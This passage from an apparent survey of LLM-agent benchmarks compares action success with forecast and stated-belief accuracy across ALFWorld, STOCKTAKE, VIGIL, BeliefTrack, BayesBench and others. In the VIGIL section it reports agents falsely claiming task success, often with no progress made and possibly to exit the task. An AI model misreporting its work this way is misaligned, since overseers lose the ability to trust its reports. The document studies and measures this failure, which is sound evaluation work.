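| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

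With the list, true targets raised success on a single attempt by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets produced 89 per cent of that gain, even though they left the model much worse at forecasting than before training. Coin flips produced 73 per cent. Correct information about the world therefore added about 3 points over wrong information and 7 over none, but most of the improvement came from something else.

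Without the list of possible actions, the order reversed. The agent with the best forecasts did worst of the three, and the one with the worst forecasts narrowly did best on single attempts. This is surprising, because knowledge of the world would seem to matter more when an agent has to work out for itself what it can do.

The results were similar in ScienceWorld, a harder simulation of school science experiments, although every agent did very badly. Agents trained on true targets forecast correctly 71.67 per cent of the time and those trained on mismatched targets 10.08 per cent, but they succeeded in 1.65 and 1.14 per cent of attempts. The difference in success was also small on ALFWorld under another training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the next observation. Agents succeeded 29.29 per cent of the time with true observations and 26.69 per cent with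 mismatched ones.

All three kinds of training changed how the agents behaved. With the list, 63 per cent of the untrained agent's steps produced no executed action, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating itself. After training, 14 to 20 per cent of steps produced no executed action, and repetition fell to about 2 or 3 per cent. In their written reasoning, the trained agents more often compared actions or revised earlier conclusions. These habits help an agent regardless of its beliefs about microwaves. Che and colleagues do not explain how random rewards produce these changes, though other researchers had already found that uninformative rewards can raise models' scores on reasoning tests.

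The forecast column also contains a warning for anyone who wants to score forecasts. Coin-flip training raised forecast accuracy on ALFWorld by 7 points, compared with 11 for true targets, although it gave the model no feedback about what really happened. Some of the rise in a forecast score may thus come from the same general improvement in habits that raises an action score. (In ScienceWorld, coin flips lowered forecast accuracy slightly.)

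Che and colleagues also kept the rewards but shuffled them among the eight predictions for each step. Success per attempt with the list fell by 8.9 points for true targets and by 2.8 for mismatched ones, so tying the reward to what the model had written helped, even when the target was wrong. Shuffling made the mismatched model slightly worse at acting but raised its forecast accuracy from 27.25 to 49.58 per cent.

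In one of the mismatched model's runs, the agent took the right action after wrongly predicting that it would fail. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in the bin, and it was holding the apple in front of an open microwave that contained an egg. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside. It considered the stove, wavered, and finally decided to try the microwave just in case. The microwave heated the apple, and the agent finished the task in 14 steps.

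An action score gives this step full marks, while a forecast score records an error. Both scores are correct, and the step may have been rational. Trying the microwave took one move, so it could be worth doing even for an agent that gave it a small chance of working. A yes-or-no forecast can't distinguish that agent from one that acted against a firm belief, but a stated probability could. The mistaken belief would matter more in a task where a failed attempt had worse consequences.

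The main weakness of the audit is the model. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the models that now lead agent benchmarks. Without the list, 98 per cent of its steps failed before training, so it had a great deal to gain just from learning to produce valid commands. A strong model already does that, so practice of any kind would presumably help it less. It is an open question whether true forecasts would then account for a larger share of the remaining gain. In a visual web-browsing test, Che and colleagues found that coin flips raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 34.83 to 39.80 per cent, but the model there was of the same size and generation.

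### Facts and decisions about the same moment

If an agent knows the relevant facts and still acts badly, the fault must lie in how it turns knowledge into action. Schmied and colleagues found an early case of this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 study of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A standard strategy adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. The language model Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about these totals 87 per cent of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still picked the option with the best payoff so far in 58 per cent of cases, and the option its own calculation favoured in only 21 per cent.

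There the model calculated and chose in the same response. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested the two separately in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They took 19,663 moments from household and cooking games, customer service, web browsing and similar tasks, and asked a model what the agent should do next. They also asked it factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying, or whether a policy allowed a certain action. No answer was used as input for another. They tested seventeen fast systems, which pick from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first.

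Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came when the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share. Li and colleagues call wrong actions of this kind the characteristic failure of strong models.

The finding that 85 per cent of GPT-6.1's wrong actions followed a correct reading is less striking than it sounds, because GPT-6.1 got all the facts right at 94 per cent of moments. If its reading had no bearing on its actions, about 94 per cent of its wrong actions would have followed a correct reading. Knowing the facts did go with acting well. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 90 per cent of the time when it had every fact right and 70 per cent when it had at least one wrong. For the six best systems the difference ranged from 11 to 19 points. The connection is real but loose, since a system that had misread something still acted correctly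 in well over half of cases.

Li and colleagues used the game simulators to replay the actions that had been marked wrong, and found that between 5 and 42 per cent were as good as the official answer, depending on the system and the game. Among the actions marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly, the share was 34 per cent in ALFWorld, 64 per cent in a grid-based game and 96 per cent in the cooking game. At least in these games, much of the supposedly typical failure of strong models, acting wrongly after a correct reading, consists of answers that the marking scheme should have accepted.

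A more basic problem is that the factual questions may omit something the decision depends on. Someone who knows how much stock a shop has and how fast it sells can still order the wrong amount without being told the delivery time. Li and colleagues give a test for this. If two moments have the same correct answers to every factual question but no correct action in common, those facts can't determine the action, and a wrong choice doesn't prove that the model failed to use what it knew.

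They therefore built 1,200 artificial moments in which the facts do determine the action. Each comes with an ordered list of rules and the instruction to apply the first one whose condition holds. The history of events determines which conditions are true and also includes some irrelevant facts. JEV, a fast commercial system, answered the relevant factual questions almost perfectly. Given only a list of the facts, it also chose the right action every time. Given the full history, it chose correctly only 79 per cent of the time. Its errors included skipping a rule that applied and reacting to a fact that was true but irrelevant. When the question also included JEV's own earlier answers, its accuracy rose to 97 per cent, and a short program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6 per cent.

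GPT-6.1 chose correctly from the history 93 per cent of the time, and its errors were of a different kind. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had got at least one relevant fact wrong. Showing it its own answers didn't help, because those answers contained the same mistakes.

If a benchmark had recorded JEV's beliefs, nearly all of them would have been correct, even though a fifth of its actions were wrong. That record would have been useful for ruling out wrong beliefs as the main cause of the errors, but it would not have explained them. With GPT-6.1, the recorded beliefs would have explained most of the errors. Since most agents now reason before they act, the GPT-6.1 result is probably the better guide, though it comes from one model and from rules far simpler than those of a real business.

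In open-ended tasks, knowing the facts helps less, because the agent also has to decide what to aim for. On 644 household moments, JEV acted correctly 72 per cent of the time. Giving it all the facts a planner would need raised this by 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching the mug, raised it by 16. GPT-6.1 named the benchmark's sub-goal in only 35 per cent of these moments but acted correctly in 95 per cent, so its answers about its plan predicted its actions poorly.

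Extra information sometimes lowered accuracy. When Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had already found one of two objects it needed, giving it a correct list of the places it had not yet searched cut its accuracy from 66 to 34 per cent. The model searched when it should have fetched the object it had found. Requiring an agent to write a report before acting could have a similar effect if the report draws its attention to the wrong things.

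These questions are all about the present or the past, so they test whether an agent has an accurate belief state, or part of one, and not whether it can forecast. STOCKTAKE, the supply-chain test by Deb and Krishnan, checks for the same gap between belief and action over a longer task.

### Predictions that improved action

Prediction has helped agents in other experiments, which differ from the audit by Che and colleagues in what the model predicts or how it uses the prediction.

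Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, argue that the next observation is a poor thing to train on, because it contains whatever the environment prints and may omit what the agent needs to know. In their method, the agent writes down three beliefs about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could change its next action. A search then finds relevant steps from other runs, and a second language model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent trains on the resulting text, instead of the next observation, before it practises the task.

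On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.0 per cent success after ordinary training. Learning to predict the next observation beforehand raised this to 76.8 per cent, and learning the answers to its own questions raised it to 83.1 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 84.6, 86.7 and 90.1 per cent.

Those results include a long period of reinforcement learning, which can hide a poor start. When the small model had only imitated 32 successful runs, its success rate was 12.0 per cent without prediction training, 3.1 per cent with next-observation training and 24.7 per cent with training on the agent's own questions. In a separate comparison across four environments, next-observation training raised success on science tasks from 70.2 to 79.8 per cent but lowered it on shopping tasks from 94.5 to 83.0 per cent.

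Training on general reasoning, with no evidence from the environment, raised Cai and colleagues' small model from 12.0 to only 14.8 per cent, so most of the gain required the evidence. This partly addresses the suspicion, suggested by the audit, that any sensible text would have worked as well as the answers. A stricter control would have paired each question with evidence about something else. The answers also didn't have to be perfect. A panel of three language models judged 80 per cent of a sample to be factually supported, and human judges, who looked at fewer examples, judged 70 per cent to be.

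Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, kept the ordinary next observation but added a judgement of its value. They point out that an action's importance has little to do with how much text it produces. Opening a cabinet may print a long list of objects irrelevant to the task, while heating a mug prints one short line and may decide whether the task succeeds. A predictor that got every word of the list right but missed the line about the mug would look very accurate.

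Gao and colleagues' method uses a critic, a model that estimates the agent's chance of eventual success from a given situation. The agent proposes four actions, a world model predicts what each would lead to, and the critic compares the predicted situations. They first tested this on ALFWorld without changing the agent. When the agent took the action it had proposed most often, it succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time. When the critic chose by predicted outcomes, success rose to 61.7 per cent with an untrained world model and 66.4 per cent with a trained one. When the critic saw the real outcomes instead of predictions, success reached 70.4 per cent. Better forecasts led to better decisions in this test because the critic used them to choose the agent's actions.

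The full method, WM-PPO, uses these comparisons to train the agent, which then acts without the world model or the critic. It raised success from 63.5 to 87.5 per cent on ALFWorld and from 39.3 to 52.9 per cent on ScienceWorld, compared with standard reinforcement learning on a similar amount of experience. Part of the gain came from replaying some runs from the middle with a different action, which alone raised success to 78.5 and 40.8 per cent. The predictions and their valuation account for the remaining gain, about 9 points on ALFWorld and 12 on ScienceWorld.

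Gao and colleagues also tested an existing method that trains the agent to predict the next observation without judging its value. The method reached 85.4 per cent on ALFWorld, nearly as good as WM-PPO, but 35.6 per cent on ScienceWorld, slightly below standard training. Each figure comes from a single run. Most ALFWorld tasks follow the same routine, whereas success in ScienceWorld often depends on an intermediate condition, such as a connected circuit, whose importance isn't obvious from the text.

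Forecast accuracy still mattered for WM-PPO. In one ScienceWorld run, the researchers stopped updating the world model while the agent kept learning and reaching new situations. The forecasts became less accurate and the comparisons less reliable. The success rate was 38.7 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for the same version of the method with an up-to-date world model.

Perfect forecasts can also be nearly useless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, studied agents that operate desktop software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent proposes three actions, and a second copy of the same model, acting as judge, picks one. In one condition, the researchers carried out each proposed action on a virtual computer, saved the resulting screenshots, and reset the machine. The judge could then see the actual result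 of each action before choosing, a forecast that no world model could improve on.

Without instructions for the task, looking two steps ahead in this way raised success from 43.8 to 48.0 per cent when the agent had 15 steps, and from 47.4 to 50.6 per cent when it had 50. Looking one step ahead made almost no difference. When the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for the task, success was 51.7 per cent with 15 steps, and looking ahead did not improve it significantly. A real agent would have to rely on text descriptions of the future written by a language model, and these were no better than a tutorial alone and sometimes worse.

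A tutorial may make forecasts redundant, since it describes what each step does. But Nguyen and colleagues also used another language model to sort the causes of 2,116 failed runs in which the agent had real future screenshots. The most common cause was that the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. The next was that the judge failed to identify from the screenshots which action made progress, and so kept choosing one that had already failed. All the judges were off-the-shelf models that hadn't been trained to use such information, so a trained judge might benefit more, as the critic in WM-PPO did.

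| What the model did with predictions | Test | Success without (%) | Success with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised predicting the next observation (Cai and colleagues) | ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 |
| Practised answering its own questions (Cai and colleagues) | ALFWorld | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Practised predicting the next observation (Gao and colleagues) | ScienceWorld | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| Learned from comparisons of predicted outcomes (Gao and colleagues) | ScienceWorld | 40.8 | 52.9 |
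| Saw real outcomes two steps ahead, no tutorial (Nguyen and colleagues) | Desktop tasks, 15 steps | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Saw real outcomes two steps ahead, with tutorial (Nguyen and colleagues) | Desktop tasks, 15 steps | 51.7 | 51.6 |

The models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The large gains came when the prediction concerned something the decision depended on, or when a trained critic had judged the value of the predicted outcome. A benchmark that scores forecasts should ask about things that matter to the agent's decisions. For example, it is better to ask a vending agent whether the supplier will deliver before the machine runs out than what the next email will say.

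### Why neither score can stand in for the other

An agent can therefore act correctly without a fully correct picture of the world. The clearest example comes from the coding tasks in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. Li and colleagues asked two systems for the next step at 300 moments in the repair of a program, and both chose correctly every time. On factual questions about the same moments, one scored 97 per cent and the other 85. Scoring only their actions would have missed this difference, because both had the maximum score.

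An agent can also understand its environment accurately and still act badly. In the customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues changed one entry in a customer's record so that the company's policy now required a different action. Four leading systems answered every factual question about the altered records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22 to 57 per cent of the cases where they should have.

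This creates a difficulty for the combined score *A* + *λF*. Take the two agents from the audit that had to act without a list. The one trained on true observations had an action score of 8.95 and a forecast score of 57.00, and the one trained on mismatched observations had 14.52 and 27.25. The totals are equal when

$$8.95+57.00\,\lambda \;=\; 14.52+27.25\,\lambda,$$

which gives a *λ* of about 0.19. With any larger weight, the agent that completes fewer tasks ranks first. Someone choosing an agent to do the chores would want the other one.

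## Requiring the agent to state what it believes

Keeping the two scores separate avoids that difficulty, but a benchmark still has to decide what form a stated belief should take and what makes it correct. Researchers have tried formats ranging from a paragraph of free text to a probability for every possible hidden state. For the late delivery described earlier, the formats would look like this:

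| Format | What the agent would write | What marking requires |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "The supplier is probably just running behind." | Someone to interpret the text |
| Final report | "Delivery received" (once, at the end) | The true state at the end |
| Choice from a list | Still possible: behind schedule, closed | A complete list and a rule for ruling things out |
| Probabilities | Behind schedule 0.70, closed 0.30 | The true state, or the correct probabilities |

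### A written reason with every order

STOCKTAKE, Deb and Krishnan's supply-chain test, requires the agent to write a free-text rationale each week. The agent restocks an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Each week it sees its stock, orders in transit, recent sales, freight prices, waiting times at the port, the number of ships passing through the Suez Canal, supplier ratings and inspection results. It can pay for help, such as air freight at $15 a unit or a $30 briefing that reveals the true state of the canal. It then places one order, possibly for zero units, and writes its rationale, so each run produces 26 statements. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so noticing trouble early saves money.

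Six hidden processes produce what the agent sees: demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, the freight market, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each one moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of stress. A congested port, for example, stays congested the following week with probability 0.85, for up to eight weeks. The processes don't affect one another, and the agent can't affect them, so its actions only change how much each problem costs.

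This independence makes runs comparable, because every agent that plays the same seed (the number that starts the random generator) faces the same problems in the same weeks. It also simplifies computing the reference posterior, the belief state that exact Bayesian updating gives, because six small calculations, one for each process, replace a much larger one over every combination of states.

Deb and Krishnan built a reference player that uses these posteriors. Each week it updates its six beliefs from the same information the agent receives, samples about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. An agent therefore can't fall short of it just by seeing less, as it could with the reference policy in RetailBench. At the other extreme, a simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the warning signs. An agent's skill is its position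 between the two:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

*C* is the total cost of a run. On seed 1, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference player averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference player saved an average of $2,169, so the agent's skill was 0.26. A skill of 0 matches the rule's cost and 1 matches the reference player's, but an agent can score below 0 or above 1.

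A small language model, GPT-5 mini, grades the rationales. It reads each one without seeing the true state and lists which of the six problems the agent claims it faces that week. A remark that freight is still cheap does not count as naming freight as a problem. A spell of stress counts as detected when the agent first names it.

| Model | Stress episodes detected (%) | Mean skill | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule (of 50) |
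|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more overall than a rule that ignores warning signs. Deb and Krishnan conclude that these models fail mainly at choosing actions rather than at working out what is happening.

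Deb and Krishnan's own examples suggest that bad forecasts are hard to separate from bad decisions. On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order. In week 22 its shelves were empty, but it again ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit that it expected in weeks 23 to 25. Those units were held up by the congestion, and the delayed orders arrived together when the port cleared in week 25. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a correct diagnosis followed by a bad decision. It looks at least partly like a bad forecast of when the stock would arrive. The grader could not record that error because it only checked whether the agent had named the port.

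DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake on seed 25. It recognised that the canal had closed, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks and flew in extra units. It also ordered 80 more by sea, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. The closure lasted two weeks, and the agent finished with a skill of −1.45. Those purchases would have made more sense if the closure had lasted months. The grader's labels don't show how long the agent expected it to last.

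Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference player has an advantage here. It has the true probabilities that drive the simulation, including the 0.85 for a congested port, while the agent gets only a verbal description. Some of the gap in skill may therefore come from the agent's lack of information about how long problems tend to last, which is a fault in its world model and not in its decisions.

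Deb and Krishnan also measured how often the agent ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem, and called this the knowing-doing rate. For Claude Sonnet 5 the rate was 34 per cent, but the model ran out in only 19 per cent of the stressed weeks it failed to diagnose. The other three models showed the same pattern. Naming a problem presumably doesn't cause shortages, but severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause one, so the rate partly measures how bad the diagnosed weeks were. A shortage may also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier, before the problem began.

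Free text also leaves room for disagreement about what the agent said. When a second language model graded 100 of the weekly rationales, it listed exactly the same problems as the first in only 43 per cent of cases. The two agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether the agent had named the problems that were really present, which is the part that affects the results. Most of their disagreements concerned problems named in calm weeks, which Deb and Krishnan leave out of every measure. As a result, an agent that listed all six problems every week would detect 100 per cent of them immediately, without any penalty for false alarms. The detection figures of 84 to 88 per cent would be more informative alongside a false-alarm rate.

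A grader cannot recover probabilities that the agent never wrote down. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which describes a method for long tasks, points out that a summary in ordinary language tends to reduce a range of possibilities to one best guess. Its agents instead write short, separate claims and label each with how certain the agent is. With this method, the DeepSeek agent could have stated that the canal had certainly closed and would probably stay closed for a month, and a grader could have marked the two claims separately.

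### One report at the end

A final report is much easier to mark because the agent chooses from a few fixed answers. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test in which an agent moves around a simulated house. The agent sees only what is in front of it and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end each task with a report such as "success", "open" or "off", which a fixed rule compares with the hidden state of the house. The action score, *W*, is the share of tasks that end with the house in the required state. A second score, *B*, is the share in which the agent also reports this correctly.

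Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had nearly equal *W*, at 40.4 and 39.9 per cent, but their *B* differed by 19.7 points, at 37.1 and 17.4 per cent. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it kept going, mostly moving about the house, until it ran out of steps.

The gap between the scores is a poor guide to how reliable an agent's reports are. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was only 4.1 points, even though 69.9 per cent of its episodes ended in a false report. Because the model achieved the goal in only 25.2 per cent of episodes, it had few successes to misreport. On tasks where it only had to look at an object and report whether it was on or off, or open or closed, it was right 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for GPT-5.4.

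An agent that makes a false report may not believe it, and an agent that makes no report may only be handling the procedure badly. In ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The agent may have misjudged the scene or used the report to get out of the task, and VIGIL can't distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a compulsory report may reveal failures that a plain stop command would hide.

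### Choosing from a list at every step

A single report at the end can't show when a belief went wrong. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, in which a model has to report its beliefs after each new piece of evidence. The model gets a complete list of hypotheses and names all that are still possible. The hypotheses are rules about three numbers in one puzzle and faults in an electrical circuit in the other.

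Suppose the possible rules are "the numbers ascend", "they add up to more than 10" and "the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5". The model is told that 4, 5, 6 obeys the hidden rule, which leaves all three possible. It is then told that 9, 2, 3 also obeys the rule, which leaves only the rule about the sum. If a later message corrects the second label from "yes" to "no", the model must drop the sum rule and bring back the other two. A program computes the right answer at every turn, so nobody has to interpret the model's words.

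Xu and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its answer when new evidence adds nothing, changes it after a correction, and ignores irrelevant pressure, such as an authority figure insisting on a different answer. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on the number puzzle.

| Version of the model | Redundant evidence (%) | Correction (%) | Irrelevant pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
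| Unchanged | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| With instructions on how to track beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Trained on the number puzzle | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Trained on the circuit puzzle | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |

These rates are higher than the failure rate for single runs, because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and recorded a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent and every case equally hard, a rate of 60 per cent would mean that about 26 per cent of single runs failed. In a pilot with irrelevant material added, three larger models, including GPT-5.2, also had error rates between 20.0 and 46.7 per cent.

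Careful instructions helped this model little, but training it with rewards for correct belief reports helped a great deal, even on the puzzle it had not trained on. A developer could presumably train a model for any benchmark that uses this format. Some of the improvement would be real, but some might come from learning to report beliefs in the required format. When Xu and colleagues asked the untrained model to rank all the hypotheses, it sometimes ranked first a correct hypothesis that it had left out of its own answer.

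The list format has two drawbacks for a business simulation. It supplies the hypotheses, so it would suggest that a supplier might have closed to an agent that had never considered it. It also doesn't let the agent express degrees of belief. BeliefTrack doesn't need them because each piece of evidence either rules out a hypothesis or is consistent with it, but in a business simulation a late delivery only makes closure more likely. The models in BeliefTrack also take no actions, so their results measure how well a model tracks evidence that someone else has chosen.

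### A probability for every possibility

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared models' probabilities with exact Bayesian answers as evidence arrived. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and read off the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, instead of asking it to write down numbers. They repeated each question with the answers in different positions to cancel any preference for one position. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

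In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips is (1 + number of heads) / (2 + *t*). After 8 heads in 10 flips, it is 9/12, or 0.75. The smaller models' predictions were often too close to 0.5, and the larger models' predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

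Another task separates a belief about a hidden state from the forecast that should follow from it. The model sees 50 film ratings by one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian answer as half the sum of the absolute differences, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, beliefs of 0.70 and 0.30 are 50 points from beliefs of 0.20 and 0.80.

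| Model | Distance on the user's type | Distance on the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

In both families, the larger model identified the user more accurately but forecast the user's behavior less accurately. A benchmark that scored only beliefs about the hidden state would have missed this. The models had only each type's average rating for a film, whereas the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings, so some gap between their forecasts was unavoidable. It's not obvious that this explains why the larger models did worse.

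BayesBench involves no actions either. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tests models that act on their beliefs, using a variant of chess with a hidden target. Each player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". This is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the role to another piece. On every turn the model chooses a move and gives probabilities for which enemy piece is the Regent, with a separate figure for each main candidate and one for all the other pieces together. The program records where the Regent really is.

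Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50 per cent chance of being the Regent, and it was right once. Four other model configurations were right between 14 and 50 per cent of the time, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures. In one game, Gemini gave the Regent a 70 per cent chance of being on one square, 20 per cent on another and zero on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece was the Regent. An action score would record a win, even though Gemini had given that piece no chance of being the Regent.

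The result is stronger evidence of overconfidence than of a failure to find the Regent. The opponent moved the role at nearly random times. No method that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably did better than assigning every piece the same probability, so a sensible player would seldom have been confident.

### How the request changes the answer

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), a sequel to the same chess study, gives reason to worry about ranking models by their stated beliefs. It measured the average squared error of the stated probabilities and subtracted the error from assigning equal probabilities for the same squares. A positive difference means that the model did worse than guessing.

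| Model and set-up | Difference from equal guesses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, original set-up, new games | +0.053 | +0.033 to +0.071 |
| Same model, rebuilt set-up, same day | +0.010 | −0.004 to +0.023 |
| Same model, rebuilt set-up, larger test | +0.024 | +0.011 to +0.036 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rebuilt set-up | −0.013 | −0.016 to −0.011 |

The original finding held up on new games, but most of the deficit disappeared when the same model played in the rebuilt set-up on the same day. That set-up differed in six ways, including a separate request for the beliefs and a different setting for how long the model reasons, so nobody knows which change mattered. The newer model, Gemini 3.7, did better than guessing. It is hard to compare the sizes of these differences because each model chooses how many squares to name. Gemini 3.1 named about 4.5 a turn, and Gemini 3.7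 named more than 8.

A full distribution would remove that choice, and Joshi tried to get one. When Gemini 3.1 had to give a probability for every enemy piece still on the board, the share of valid reports in the opening part of the game fell from 90.4 to 24.6 per cent. The invalid reports usually included a piece that was gone or left out one that was still there. Supplying the list of pieces made more reports valid, but the probabilities then depended on the order of the list. In the best version, reordering the list changed the answers by an average of 18 points on the 0–100 scale used above. At least for this weak model, the strictest format measured the ability to keep track of the pieces as much as it measured beliefs about them.

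Asking a stronger model for one well-chosen probability may be enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of a model's answers. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it did much worse for weak models.

A designer must also decide whether the agent sees its own report afterwards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs written into a model's prompt strongly influence what it does next but don't reliably improve its play. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this influence while its agents play Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to outlast the other players. After every public message, the program copies each agent's conversation, asks the copy whom it suspects, and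 keeps both question and answer out of the original.

In a comparison of 240 games, the Mafia side won 84 of 120 with the questions and 89 of 120 without. This shows no clear effect, although the data are also consistent with a difference of up to 15 percentage points. The method needs several extra model calls per agent after each message. Its answers are also unstable. Karpov and colleagues took nine saved states and asked copies of each the same question five times, and 46.7 per cent of the pairs of answers disagreed. Averaging repeated answers would help but would require even more model calls. A copy's answer also may not be the belief that guides the original agent.

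### The truth or the best available belief

Once an agent has stated a belief, the benchmark can compare it with what was really the case or with what the agent should have believed on the evidence. STOCKTAKE compares it with what was really the case, and the canal shows how that can go wrong. In the first week of trouble, the ship counts are identical for a real closure and a false alarm. Deb and Krishnan set the chance of a real closure at 0.50 and of a false alarm at 0.20, so the correct probability of a closure, given that one of the two has happened, is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

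Suppose one agent writes that it can't tell yet and will look again next week, while another announces a closure whenever the counts drop. If the closure is real, the second gets credit for detecting it at once, while the first has to wait a week. If it's a false alarm, the second loses nothing, because the measures don't count problems named in calm weeks. The grading therefore rewards the agent that overstates what it knows.

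Stated probabilities help, but only over many cases. With squared error, an agent that says 0.71 loses 0.08 if the closure is real and 0.51 if it isn't, for an average of 0.20. An agent that always says 1 loses 0 if the closure is real and 1 if it isn't, for an average of 0.29. The first agent does better in the long run, but in a 26-week episode with one or two canal scares, the second will often score better by luck.

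Scoring a forecast against the reference posterior removes the luck of the outcome, since an agent that says 0.71 when the posterior is 0.71 gets full marks whatever happens next. STOCKTAKE already computes this posterior every week, but uses it only to choose the reference player's orders, because the agents never state a probability to compare with it. Asking them for one probability about the canal would be a small change.

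Requiring agents to state their beliefs would raise a new question of fairness, however. Their instructions say that a false alarm and a real closure look the same at first, but not how common each is. An agent that answers 0.5 has reasoned well from what it was told but would still lose marks. The benchmark could give every agent the simulator's probabilities, but that would test only how well the agent updates its beliefs, not whether it can learn how the world works. Or the benchmark could compute the posterior of a reasoner that starts without knowing the probabilities and learns them, but someone would have to choose that reasoner's starting assumptions.

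Those assumptions matter most when evidence is scarce. After one flip that lands heads, BayesBench's reference gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip, because it starts with every bias equally likely. Someone who expected most coins to be nearly fair, as if they had already seen nine heads and nine tails, would estimate 11/21, or 0.52. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two estimates would be 0.75 and 0.71. A benchmark can reasonably judge an agent against the reference late in a run, but early differences may only reflect other sensible starting assumptions.

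Many environments have no computable posterior. A simulator can record that a supplier was dishonest, but nobody can calculate how likely an honest supplier would have been to write a particular email. A designer can at least keep hard cases from counting against the agent by comparing its error with that of a simple guess on the same cases, as Joshi did in chess. The designer should also expect some good agents to look undecided. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) treats nearly equal suspicion of every player as a reason not to read much into a vote against the top suspect.

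### When the answer key has the wrong model

Even when the true state is known, the answer key may depend on an interpretation that a reasonable reader could reject. One example is FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues that asks who knows what after people have joined and left a conversation. In 2026 Frei reran a fifth of it on newer models. Under the strictest score, a scenario counts only if the model correctly answers every question about people's knowledge and beliefs. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 87.5 for humans and 12.3 for GPT-4 in the original study.

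In one of the items marked wrong, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and Elena then leaves. Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes that she doesn't, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei accepts that this answer is "not obviously wrong".

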